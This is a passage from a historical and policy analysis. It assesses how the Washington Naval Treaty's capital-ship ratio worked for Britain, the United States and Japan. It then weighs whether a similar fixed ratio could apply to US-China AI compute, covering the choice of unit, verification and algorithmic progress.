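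The ratio's contribution was mainly political. It gave the Fleet Faction a number that everyone could understand, and a way to accuse those who accepted it of betraying the navy and then the emperor. Without that grievance, Katō Kanji and Ōsumi would have found it harder to remove the officers who understood why Japan needed a limit on American building. The conquest of Manchuria made a break likely, but the fight over the ratio had already forced out many of the people who might have prevented it.

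## Whether the ratio served the countries that signed it

### Compliance

All three countries kept to their capital-ship totals while the limits lasted. In March 1924 the Admiralty told Parliament that Britain had 22 capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10, as the treaty specified (Hansard, 1924). The American figure of 525,850 tons repeats the treaty's, so this was not an independent check. When an MP asked that June whether any country had broken the terms, the minister replied that Britain had not and that he "must assume" the others were complying (Hansard, 1924). That assumption was fairly safe for capital ships, which were hard to hide. The known evasions concerned the weight of cruisers and carriers.

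| Ships | Limit or declared weight, in tons | Probable weight, in tons |
|---|---|---|
| Nachi-class heavy cruisers (Japan) | 10,000 (limit) | 11,000 to 13,000 |
| Carriers Sōryū and Hiryū (Japan) | 10,500 each (declared) | More than 18,000 each |
| Carriers Lexington and Saratoga (United States) | 33,000 each (limit) | About 36,000 each |

The Japanese figures come from Zimm, and the American ones from Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the U.S. Naval Academy. The American excess equalled the 3,000 tons of extra protection that the treaty allowed on old capital ships, so the US Navy could at least argue that it was legal. Britain also protested that the Americans were modernising their battleships too thoroughly.

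The cruisers mattered most to the balance. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, reports that the Atago class was also about 3,000 tons overweight. The two classes had eight ships, so their undeclared weight came to about 24,000 tons. Japan accepted 60 percent of the American limit in heavy cruisers in 1930, but by true weight its allowance may have been closer to 74 percent. Hoffman doubts that the extra tonnage decided any battle, and credits Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal in 1942 to better tactics, training and weapons.

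The two Japanese carriers were further over their declared weight, but neither joined the fleet until after the limits had expired. Zimm suggests that having ships this overweight gave the navy another reason to want the treaties to end.

The Yamato class did not violate the limits, though writers often cite it as the worst violation. The navy laid the first keel in 1937, after the limits had expired. Hall dates the keel to late 1934, apparently confusing it with the start of design work. Japan also made good use of a legal exception by rearming its training ship, the former battlecruiser Hiei, once it was free to do so. American cruisers crippled her in battle off Guadalcanal in November 1942.

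### The savings

The British government told Parliament in March 1922 that the conference had allowed "far-reaching reductions" in the navy while keeping it equal to the next largest fleet, according to Hansard (1922). The later figures in Hansard (1925) are less impressive.

| Financial year | Navy (£ million) | Army (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913–14 | 50.2 | 31.3 |
| 1922–23 | 65.4 | 66.0 |
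| 1923–24 | 59.2 | 55.5 |
| 1925–26, estimated | 64.4 | 54.3 |

British naval spending hardly fell after 1922–23, while spending on the army, which no treaty limited, fell 18 percent. The table misses any drop in the first year, however, and doesn't include what Britain would have spent on ships it never built. The four cancelled battlecruisers would have cost £10 million each, which together is about two-thirds of a year's naval spending. Britain used part of that saving to build the Nelson and the Rodney.

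The United States wrote off a great deal of earlier spending to get its savings. According to Hansard, its naval estimate for 1924 was $322 million, slightly less than it had already spent on the fifteen unfinished ships in Hughes's plan. It recovered some of that value by finishing or converting four of them.

Japan saved the most in proportion, but carrying out the treaty was expensive at first. *Japan's Navy*, a Reuters telegram of July 1922, reports that draft estimates for 1923–24 cut gross spending by 140 million yen. They allotted 65 million of this to scrapping and rebuilding ships, leaving a net saving of about 74 million.

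Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that arms control usually ratifies cuts that governments have already decided to make. There is good evidence that this happened in 1921. In August 1919, the British Cabinet had decided to stop work on the warships under construction and told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. In August 1921, three months before the conference, the Otago Daily Times reported that Japan was cutting naval personnel by 20 percent to save money. Congress was already refusing to pay for the existing American fleet.

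But Costlow's argument does not explain the size of the cuts. In November 1921 the Japanese government still said it would build the eight-eight fleet, and Britain had just ordered new battlecruisers. Neither would have scrapped modern ships alone, and the treaty probably contributed most to the savings by getting all three countries to do so together.

### Cruisers, carriers and submarines

The naval race continued in the ships that the ratio did not cover, although Hughes had said that the treaty "ends, absolutely ends, the race in the competition of naval armaments". Navies built cruisers up to the treaty's new limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the naval historian Stephen Roskill, whom Costlow quotes, blamed the conference for "a substantial increase in the size and armament" of cruisers. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against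 155,000 for the United States. According to Asada, the Japanese navy meant its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships.

The building holiday stopped a large amount of Japanese construction, so Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control who wrote for Arms Control Wonk, exaggerates when he calls it "a fiction". Japan gave up roughly 585,000 tons of capital ships that it was building or planning, assuming the eight planned ships would have been as large as the seven it had begun. Its entire modern cruiser force of 1927 came to little more than a third of that tonnage. Japan's naval budget also fell by more than half, so it did not simply move the money from battleships to cruisers.

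The London treaty of 1930 set equal submarine limits for Japan, Britain and the United States, but Hall notes that Japan had more submarines than either of the other two because it built up to its allowance.

Aircraft carriers benefited from the ban on battleships almost by accident. In 1922 the United States had one carrier, the 12,000-ton Langley, and Japan had the 7,500-ton Hōshō. Carriers were the only ships over 10,000 tons that all three navies remained free to design. Hoffman points out that the admirals would not have chosen to spend their money on carriers. The American General Board wanted carriers up to the treaty limit but ranked them last among its requests, with battleship modernisation first. Once the navies expected the limits to end, they asked for far more battleships than carriers. The Lexington and the Saratoga, on which the US Navy learned to operate large carriers, would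 have been battlecruisers without the treaty.

Japan also gained from this. By Hoffman's count, it had three carriers in 1936 totalling 79,000 tons, almost its full allowance. The United States also had three, but was more than 50,000 tons below its allowance. The two carrier fleets were almost equal, although the treaty ratio for carriers was 5:3.

### What a race gave Japan

Japan kept much of its naval strength relative to the United States under the treaties. Zimm puts the American and Japanese fleets close to 10:7 in overall tonnage in 1936, the ratio the Japanese navy had wanted since 1907. Japan was still at about 70 percent in December 1941. In battleships and battlecruisers alone, it had ten ships to America's seventeen, or 59 percent, close to the 60 percent the Washington treaty had set for capital ships. The overall figure was higher because Congress had been slow to use the American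 allowance for other types of ship.

Congress later went well beyond the act of 1934, which had only authorised a fleet at the treaty limits. In 1938, with Japan at war in China and the limits gone, a second act raised the authorised strength by about 20 percent. In mid-1940, as Germany overran France, Congress authorised doubling the fleet's tonnage. By the following February it had approved 368 new warships and 338 other vessels. Zimm lists the surface warships under construction on 1 December 1941.

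| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 8 | 4 |
| Carriers | 5 | 3 |
| Heavy cruisers | 4 | 1 |
| Light cruisers | 22 | 4 |
| Destroyers | 43 | 9 |
| Total | 82 | 21 |

The Japanese navy expected to fall further behind the United States. According to *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, on the eve of the war it put the ratio of American to Japanese naval strength at about 10:7, or 10:7.5 without obsolete ships. But the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, and Japan had less than 320,000. Even on the most optimistic view, Japan would fall to about 50 percent of American strength in 1943 and 30 percent or less in 1944. Former Japanese officers wrote this account for the American army after the war, as part of a series, and their defeat may have made the numbers starker. But a Japanese government paper of September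 1941 also predicted that the American navy would surpass Japan's "after next autumn".

A short calculation explains why the fall would be so fast. Count the American fleet as 100 and the Japanese as 70, and suppose that the United States adds r tons for every ton Japan adds. When Japan has added x, its share of American strength is

(70 + x) / (100 + rx).

The Japanese navy estimated American shipbuilding capacity at well over three times its own, and at five or six times if the Americans converted merchant ships and turned to mass production. If the United States built three times as much as Japan, a Japanese fleet that started at 70 percent of American strength would fall below 60 percent once Japan had enlarged it by 18 percent. If the United States built five times as much, an increase of only 7 percent would have the same result. If both countries kept building, the ratio would approach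 33 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second. This calculation ignores losses and the scrapping of old ships, but no plausible correction would bring Japan back to 60 percent.

Japan was therefore much better off with a 60 percent limit than in a race with a determined United States. But the treaty did not necessarily save Japan from a 30 percent ratio in the 1920s, because Congress was not determined to race then. The German victories of 1940 did at least as much as Japan's actions to change that. Hoffman thinks that without the treaty Japan would have had about 55 percent in capital ships, only slightly below its treaty limit. The ratio is better understood as insurance that restricted Japan little in most years and was valuable only if American politics changed.

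The Fleet Faction gave up the treaty's limit on American shipbuilding. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) describes the navy's reasoning that America's economic potential mattered little if its leaders lacked the will to build. For some years this was a reasonable reading of Congress, but it was a poor bet. Japan would gain a few percentage points in relative strength if the navy was right and lose more than half of its relative strength if the navy was wrong.

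By late 1941 the navy had the 70 percent it had always called adequate for defence, and it used the figure to argue for attacking. Nagano Osami, who had led the walkout from London in 1936, was now chief of the Naval General Staff. On 4 November he told a meeting of the Supreme Military Council, with the emperor present, that if Japan began the war in early December, it had a good chance in the opening operations and in a battle with the American fleet. He added that Japan had "no sure way of bringing the enemy to his knees". Three days earlier the navy minister, Shimada Shigetarō, had warned that he could not be confident of victory if the war went into a third year. Both men could see that the ratio would soon be much worse, so waiting looked more dangerous to them than fighting.

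Asada thinks Japan misjudged the treaty from the start. He calls it a "supreme irony" that Japan adopted the idea of an inevitable war with America just when the treaty had left neither navy able to attack the other. His argument is persuasive about capital ships in the 1920s but weaker for the years after 1936, when Japan was free to build for an offensive and did so.

### What the treaty forbade and what Congress refused

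Critics in the United States and Britain make the opposite complaint, that the limits left the democracies weak when Japan broke away. In a 1990 study that Costlow quotes, Robert Gordon Kaufman found that American naval building lagged behind Japan's between 1921 and 1938. He argued that American restraint did not persuade Japan to hold back and may have tempted its navy into an unrestricted race. John Maurer, a historian at the U.S. Naval War College, says Britain and the United States made "a serious strategic blunder" in the 1930s by trying to prolong the system instead of treating its collapse as a warning.

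Both historians are right about how slowly the Americans built. How much the treaties caused this depends on what they prohibited.

| | Under the treaties | What Congress paid for |
|---|---|---|
| New battleships | None from 1922 to 1936, except the two it was finishing | The two permitted ships |
| Aircraft carriers | Up to 135,000 tons | More than 50,000 tons below the limit in 1936 |
| Cruisers and destroyers | No total limit until 1930 | Still below the limits in the mid-1930s |
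| Defences of Hawaii | No restriction | Almost nothing |
| Bases in Guam and the Philippines | No new works until the end of 1936 | No main base before 1922 either |

From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines. President Herbert Hoover asked for no new ships in four years. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to London in 1930 and ran the War Department during the Second World War, later wrote that "Congress and the President, supported by the public", rather than the treaty, had prevented naval building. Krepon agrees, pointing out that in 1936, the last year of the limits, American plans would not have brought the fleet up to treaty strength until 1942.

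Stimson was defending his own treaty, but the timing of American shipbuilding supports him. If the limits had been holding Congress back, building should have surged when they ended. Instead, Maurer and Maurer describe Roosevelt as still trying in 1936 to bring Japan back to negotiations through American restraint, and the great expansion came only in 1940. The limits may even have helped Roosevelt in 1934, because he could ask Congress for a fleet that the United States had already agreed was reasonable.

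Kaufman has a better argument about expectations. He found that Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next conference might order it to scrap. Hall found the same in Britain, where the Treasury stressed each coming conference as a reason not to spend, and the government cut its cruiser programme in 1927 and 1929 partly in the hope that other countries would do likewise. The treaties did not require any of this, but it would not have happened without them. Still, the British army was cut more deeply without a disarmament treaty, so expectations probably mattered less than a general wish to save money.

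The ban on building battleships did more lasting damage to British industry. Shipyards could build merchant ships instead, but factories that made heavy guns or armour plate had no other customers. By the end of the 1920s Vickers-Armstrong was the only supplier left, and the Admiralty was giving it small orders to preserve its plant and skilled workforce. When Britain began to rearm in 1935, it therefore had less industrial capacity than one would expect from the size of its fleet. The United States had a smaller specialised industry to lose and started to rebuild in 1933.

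Article XIX drew the angriest criticism after the war. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's summary, Samuel Eliot Morison wrote that disarmament had left Guam and the Philippines defenceless and that Americans had died as a result. The United States did lose both, and the article prohibited the bases that might have helped to hold them. But Congress also neglected Hawaii, which the article did not cover. In February 1939, after the ban had lapsed, the House of Representatives voted down $5 million to deepen the harbour at Guam.

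Britain's experience at Singapore suggests that a base alone would not have been enough. Britain completed its base there in 1937, but by then the danger from Germany and Italy kept the fleet in Europe.

### How far the treaty changed anything

Hall makes the harshest judgement, calling the 5:3 ratio "a disastrous mistake". He argues that it insulted Japan and isolated the Japanese who had supported it, and that because of the freeze on bases it did not even give Britain and the United States the strength to protect their interests in East Asia. Japan could then expand in China from 1931 without fear of either navy. He concedes that the treaties neither began this shift in power nor were its main cause. Britain had already brought most of its fleet home before 1914, and in 1921 the Americans had no base from which to fight near Japan. A tougher treaty would have needed governments willing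 to pay for a large fleet in Asian waters, and there were none.

Costlow argues that Japan wanted military advantage from the treaty, not better relations. He relies on a remark about keeping Britain and America "tied down", which he attributes to Katō Tomosaburō. The remark appears to come from the navy's 1928 review, five years after Katō died, and Katō's own main reason for accepting the treaty was to avoid a war. Costlow's claim that the agreement did not keep relations friendly for long is better supported.

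Maurer concludes that arms control "reflects the larger international environment more than it shapes that environment". In *The National Interest* he stresses how much the treaty depended on the political and economic mood of 1921. Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, is more hopeful. She distinguishes agreements that settle political disputes along with armaments from those that limit only weapons, and argues that the first kind can change relations between powers. The conference of 1921 and 1922 was of the first kind, since the naval treaty came with a replacement for the Anglo-Japanese alliance and an agreement on China. The London treaty of 1930 dealt only with ships, and within two years Japan's conquest of Manchuria had undone the political settlement that the ship limits depended on.

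Japan's break with the system supports Maurer, but relations between Britain and the United States give Goldman a good case. In 1921 the two countries were close to a naval building race. Although parity left Britain's scattered fleet at a disadvantage, Hall considers it an unqualified success in letting Britain give up first place with little friction, and so keep the goodwill of a country whose industry it would need in a major war. By 1936 the two countries had stopped building against each other, and their navies were co-operating against Germany and Japan.

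## What a fixed ratio would count in an AI agreement

Britain, the United States and Japan could bargain over a ratio because their navies accepted a common unit, the ton of standard displacement. An AI agreement would also need a unit, and the usual candidate is compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train AI models and run them for customers. The paper *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, calls access to AI chips the most important ingredient of AI development. But negotiators could measure compute in chips, arithmetic operations or electric power, and the size of the American lead over China depends on which they choose.

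### Three designs

Writers on AI have cited the naval treaty since at least 2022, when Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, included it in a survey of past arms control. They were studying which military uses of AI governments might agree to restrict. Dividing compute between two rivals is a different problem, and there are three basic ways to do it.

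An equal ceiling gives every country the same limit, whatever it has at the start. Japan proposed this for navies from 1934 to 1936. A freeze keeps each country at its holdings on a chosen day, which preserves the existing balance. In a negotiated ratio, the countries agree on a proportion and then cut or build until they reach it. Hughes described his plan as a freeze, but the treaty was partly a negotiated ratio, because he chose round figures for the ceilings and gave the United States parity with Britain, which it did not yet have.

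One detailed AI proposal that draws on the treaty sets the same limit for every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI is a nonprofit that thinks AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The draft would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that AI chips perform. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

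Scher and colleagues cite the naval treaty for naming the ships to scrap in a table, setting limits that forced the powers to cut what they already had, and committing them to share inventories and report replacements. Their draft sets the same limits for both countries instead of borrowing the 5:5:3 ratio, and they concede that the plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

Despite that concession, the American lead in chips could last or even grow, because the draft limits the size of each training run but not how many chips a country owns. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility under monitoring. The owners could still run existing models on these chips, and factories could keep making more if inspectors tracked them.

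The United States would lose the ability to turn that lead into better models. According to *Huawei Horinger*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s. At half the H100's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. Both countries could reach the limit within a day, so ten times as many chips would help very little with any one permitted run.

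No prominent proposal for an AI agreement appears to fix an unequal ratio between the United States and China. The purpose of Scher and colleagues' draft helps explain why it does not. The naval powers feared one another's battleships, so it mattered how many each had, whereas Scher and colleagues fear the AI itself, whoever builds it. Ceilings of 5 and 3 make little sense as safety limits. If 3 is the most that anyone can safely have, then 5 is dangerous, and if 5 is safe, there is no safety reason to hold the country that is behind to 3.

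MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) finds all the usual analogies for its plan unsatisfactory, including arms limits that preserve the status quo. It prefers to compare the plan to alliances of rivals against a common enemy, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany. A ratio would suit governments mainly worried about each other.

### How large the American lead is

Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. This is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to a Taiwanese news report on the estimates (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, in a summary of 27 October 2026, puts the American share of the compute delivered since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising, and was 78 percent of new compute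 in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026).

These figures count chips by location, and the gap in ownership is wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent combined. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

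| What one counts | American amount for each Chinese unit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | At most 4.6 | October 2026 |
| Compute delivered since 2022 | About 7 | October 2026 |
| Compute owned by companies, without smuggled chips | About 14 | End of 2025 |
| Compute in the yearly output of Nvidia and Huawei | More than 25 | Forecast for 2026 |

The first row is an upper limit. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, so the ratio would be 4.6 to 1 if the United States had all the rest. The last row overstates the gap between the two countries' supplies because it compares two manufacturers, and Nvidia sells to many countries.

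Smuggling makes even the best of these estimates uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is roughly a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a total equivalent to about two million H100s. If the estimate of legal and Chinese-made chips is right, that total could be anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million. A proportionally similar range for Japan's fleet would run from ten capital ships to eighteen. The experts who met at Washington in 1921 argued about which ships to count, but they did not face that much uncertainty about how many Japan would keep.

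According to a study Anthropic cites, the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it campaigns for those controls and competes with Chinese developers, but the number falls within Epoch AI's own range, so tenfold is a fair round figure for the American lead.

The two countries' models are much closer than that. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that American models were "at least several months ahead". Stanford University researchers had already written that spring that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", in a study quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

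A tenfold lead in compute would by itself suggest a longer gap. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the compute could train an equally capable model after log 10 / log 3 years, or about two years and one month.

The real gap is shorter, likely for several reasons. American compute belongs to competing companies, which also use much of it to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training. Anthropic credits China's talented researchers, but also blames gaps in the export controls and "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers.

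Each side could choose a measure that suited it. An American negotiator who wanted to freeze the balance could propose 10:1 based on compute, while a Chinese negotiator could propose near equality based on the models. In 1921 the Americans and the Japanese also preferred counting methods that favoured them, but those methods gave Japan between 55 and 70 percent of the American fleet, whereas the choice of unit in an AI agreement could change the ratio by a factor of ten.

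### An example with holdings of 10 and 1

Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1. The three designs would then require very different things.

| Design | Leader | Follower | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present holdings | Keeps 10 and builds no more | Keeps 1 and builds no more | 10:1 |
| Equal ceiling of 1 | Destroys 9 | Keeps 1 and builds no more | 1:1 |
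| Ceilings of 5 and 3 | Destroys 5 | May build 2 | 5:3 |

Under a 5:3 ratio, the leader would destroy half of its compute while the follower tripled its own. In 1922, by contrast, all three navies scrapped ships. The United States gave up 59 percent of its tonnage and Japan 58 percent. Scrapping alone brought them close to the agreed ratio.

It did so because the countries had started near that ratio. If two countries cut their holdings by the same percentage, the ratio between them does not change. By most counts Japan already had 55 to 63 percent of American strength, so roughly equal percentage cuts would leave it with about 60 percent. If two countries instead started with holdings of 10 and 1 and both cut by half, they would keep 5 and 0.5, and the ratio would still be 10:1.

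To reach 5:3 by destruction alone, the leader would have to cut its compute to five-thirds of the follower's, or about 1.7 units. It would destroy 83 percent of its compute while the follower destroyed none. Hughes could tell each country that the others were making a comparable sacrifice, but an American president who proposed a 5:3 ratio for compute could not tell Congress the same thing.

The follower would also need a source for its two extra units. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, so China might take years to fill its allowance by itself. The leader could transfer two of the five units it was giving up and destroy the other three. The naval treaty prohibited such transfers of warships, and the American government, which now restricts chip exports to China, would probably find transferring chips harder to accept than destroying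 them.

A freeze looks simpler, but its result would depend heavily on the date. Epoch AI researcher Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that rate held steady, the past twelve months would account for 60 percent of all the AI compute ever sold, and the world's stock would grow by more than a third in four months.

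The governments had about four months between Hughes's first soundings in July 1921 and his speech in November. No country could build a whole battleship in that time, but Japan finished the Mutsu, which was already far advanced, and the quarrel over whether to count it changed which ships each power kept. Advance notice of an AI freeze would distort the count much more, because both countries would have time to buy a great many chips. Negotiators could avoid this by using sales and customs records to work out what each country held on a date before the talks began, but smugglers try to keep their chips out of those records.

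### Chips, performance and power

A useful unit has to be one that other governments can check. It also has to keep its meaning for as long as the agreement lasts, even as hardware and software improve.

Counting chips is the simplest method. Inspectors could visit a data centre, check serial numbers and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. But chips are much easier to hide than ships, and sixteen H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, take up very little space. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. This is easier because only a few companies can make advanced chips. Developers are also learning to train one model across many separate sites, so a country might not need one large building to break the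 rules.

The bigger problem with counting chips is that new ones provide much more compute than old ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the number of TPUs shipped, the chips Google uses in place of Nvidia's, rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the compute they provided doubled. A limit on the number of chips would be like a naval treaty that limited the number of battleships but not their size.

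Chip performance is a better unit. Scher and colleagues define an "H100-equivalent" as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the rated speed of one H100. A chip three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents. Like standard displacement, rated speed is a convention, since chips rarely sustain it in real work. Epoch AI warns that the rated speed of Chinese chips in particular may not reflect how well they perform.

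Rated speed also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal when a finished model is answering users. Scher and colleagues consider these less important than operations per second, though they include memory in their definition of a monitored cluster. More recent evidence makes their ranking look doubtful for running models, though perhaps not for training them. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its compute grew 2.6 times. A country at its ceiling might therefore have gained about 77 percent in useful capacity by replacing its chips with better-designed ones of the same rated speed.

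Counting memory can also give a very different ratio from counting compute. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips) as Huawei in 2028, and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Nvidia's lead in compute would then be about 100 to 1.

Electric power is the easiest of these units to see from outside. Scher and colleagues think that the size and power draw of a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents make it hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. Data centres with fewer than 100 are very difficult to find. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment, much as a naval attaché could estimate a battleship's weight from its dimensions.

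But a megawatt does not support the same amount of compute everywhere. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt that its computers use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or nearly 900 per megawatt. A limit on power would favour the country with the more efficient chips, and both countries could increase their compute within the limit by replacing old chips. Measuring power also does not show what the computers are doing. Scher and colleagues propose that countries keep AI chips apart from ordinary ones where possible, partly because a mixed site is harder to check.

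The table shows the result if the United States and China agreed on 5:3 in each unit and both filled their allowances. The chip row is based on China having 18 percent of the world's chips and 10 percent of the world's compute, which implies that the average Chinese chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The power row uses the figures for OpenAI and Horinger, and the memory row uses the 2028 forecast for Nvidia and Huawei. These are rough illustrations because chips vary within each country.

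| Unit of the 5:3 limit | Resulting ratio in operations per second |
|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1.7:1 |
| Data-centre power | About 3:1 |
| Number of chips | About 3.3:1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 15:1 |

The published ratio would be the same in every row. A government that cared mainly about status might accept any row, but its engineers would consider the last one a defeat.

### Operations and algorithms

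The number of operations in a training run is closer to what worries Scher and colleagues, because developers have made models more capable mostly by training them with more operations. But nobody can count operations from a satellite image. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the owner of a data centre record what its chips did, and that inspectors rerun some of the jobs to check the records. The owner would then have to show that the unrecorded hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a government were determined to cheat, partly because the inspectors need a computer that both sides trust.

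A limit on training also misses some ways of improving a model, such as letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that limits on training may not be enough, and would rather have an agreement soon than redesign it later.

Better algorithms weaken all of these limits. If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as many at the start, even if the written limit stayed the same.

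Algorithms could also upset a ratio between two countries. At the same rate of progress, a 5:3 advantage in compute equals log(5/3) / log 3 years of algorithmic progress, or about five and a half months. A follower that got six months ahead in algorithms would cancel it. If the leader was six months ahead instead, its advantage would grow from about 1.7:1 to 2.9:1. Neither change would require new chips. The three navies could not change the ratio between their fleets nearly as fast.

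Scher and colleagues respond by proposing a ban on research that would make frontier AI more capable or its training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, intelligence and protection for whistleblowers. The plan needs such a ban because a limit on operations cannot last if researchers keep reducing how many they need. But the ban is the most intrusive part of the plan. The naval treaty let designers draw up any ship they liked, and Japan started designing the Yamato class two years before the limits expired.

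### The objection that AI has no tonnage

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against any such agreement shortly before a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping, though it supports talks between the two countries as long as they sign nothing. It writes that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". It points out that the number of parameters in a model, the values set during training, does not reliably show how capable the model is. It adds that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it.

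Parameters are a weak example, because Scher and colleagues do not propose to limit them. They would limit computing operations and monitor chips, and they define an H100-equivalent at least as exactly as the naval treaty defined a ton. Tonnage was not a reliable guide to fighting power either, because British guns outranged those of an American fleet of equal tonnage. The powers could still use tonnage because they could check it well enough and none of them could easily evade a limit on it.

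By that standard, chip performance is a reasonable unit for large data centres. R Street is more persuasive about how quickly the unit would lose its meaning. The treaty's drafters expected a battleship to serve for twenty years. Ten years of algorithmic progress at the present rate would make each operation about 59,000 times as effective. The trend may well not last that long, but even three years of it would change what a ceiling allowed far more than any improvement in gunnery did in the 1920s. An agreement would need either a ban on research or regular cuts in its limits, and the negotiators would have to reopen the bargain for each cut.

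R Street's claim that a lawful programme looks like an unlawful one is true for an outsider, but less so for an inspector with access to the building. Scher and Thiergart describe a fairly simple check that restricts how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still send text to users, but it could not exchange the much larger amounts of data that groups need to train a model together. They believe that, with enough political will and access, countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they had to do so very soon. They admit, though, that most of the methods they review need years of further research. An AI agreement would need inspectors from the first day, whereas the naval treaty had none.

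The institute also argues that the naval treaty rewarded Japan for leaving, because when Japan withdrew in 1934, the others had planned their navies around limits it no longer recognised. This is partly right, since Britain had lost much of its arms industry by then. But Japan's notice freed every country from the tonnage limits on the same day, and the Japanese navy later expected the naval race to leave it far below 60 percent of American strength. Scher and colleagues' draft would also avoid some of the damage that Britain suffered, because it lets chip factories keep working.

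R Street's comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is more persuasive. The Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while the countries that complied did not know they had a reason to respond. A data centre with 100,000 chips is more like a shipyard than a secret laboratory, so a government that filled one with forbidden chips would probably be caught. A small team working on better algorithms would be much harder to detect. If an agreement limited only data centres, countries would probably compete on algorithms instead, as they turned to cruisers after 1922, but this time their rivals might not notice.

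## Whether a leader and a follower in AI would accept and keep an unequal ratio

Two governments that had agreed on a unit of compute would still have to decide which of them got the larger share. The follower would sign only if the ratio left it better off than a race would, and the leader would sign only if the ratio left it better off than trying to win that race.

### The room for a bargain

Treat control over advanced AI as 100 points for the two countries to divide. The follower thinks a race would leave it with f points, while the leader thinks a race would leave the follower with l points. Racing also costs each of them g points' worth of money and danger. The follower will then accept any share of at least f − g, and the leader will concede anything up to l + g. A deal is possible only if

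f − l ≤ 2g.

Suppose the leader expects the follower to end up with 10 points, the follower expects 45, and each would lose 10 by racing. The follower wants at least 35 and the leader will concede at most 20, so they race. If both come to fear the race more and put that loss at 20 points, any share between 25 and 30 suits them both.

The naval bargain of 1921 fits fairly well with the idea that a country accepts a ratio when it expects to do no better in a race. Hughes and Katō Tomosaburō both expected the United States to win a shipbuilding race, and neither wanted to pay for one. By 1934 the officers running the Japanese navy doubted that America would keep building, so they expected more from a race and were no longer satisfied with the old ratio.

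In AI the two estimates could easily differ widely, because the United States has about ten times as much compute as China but its models are only months ahead. The leader may also see winning as very valuable. Anthropic argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, and that the United States and its allies must therefore stay ahead.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes year by year how the United States and China might strike a deal. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

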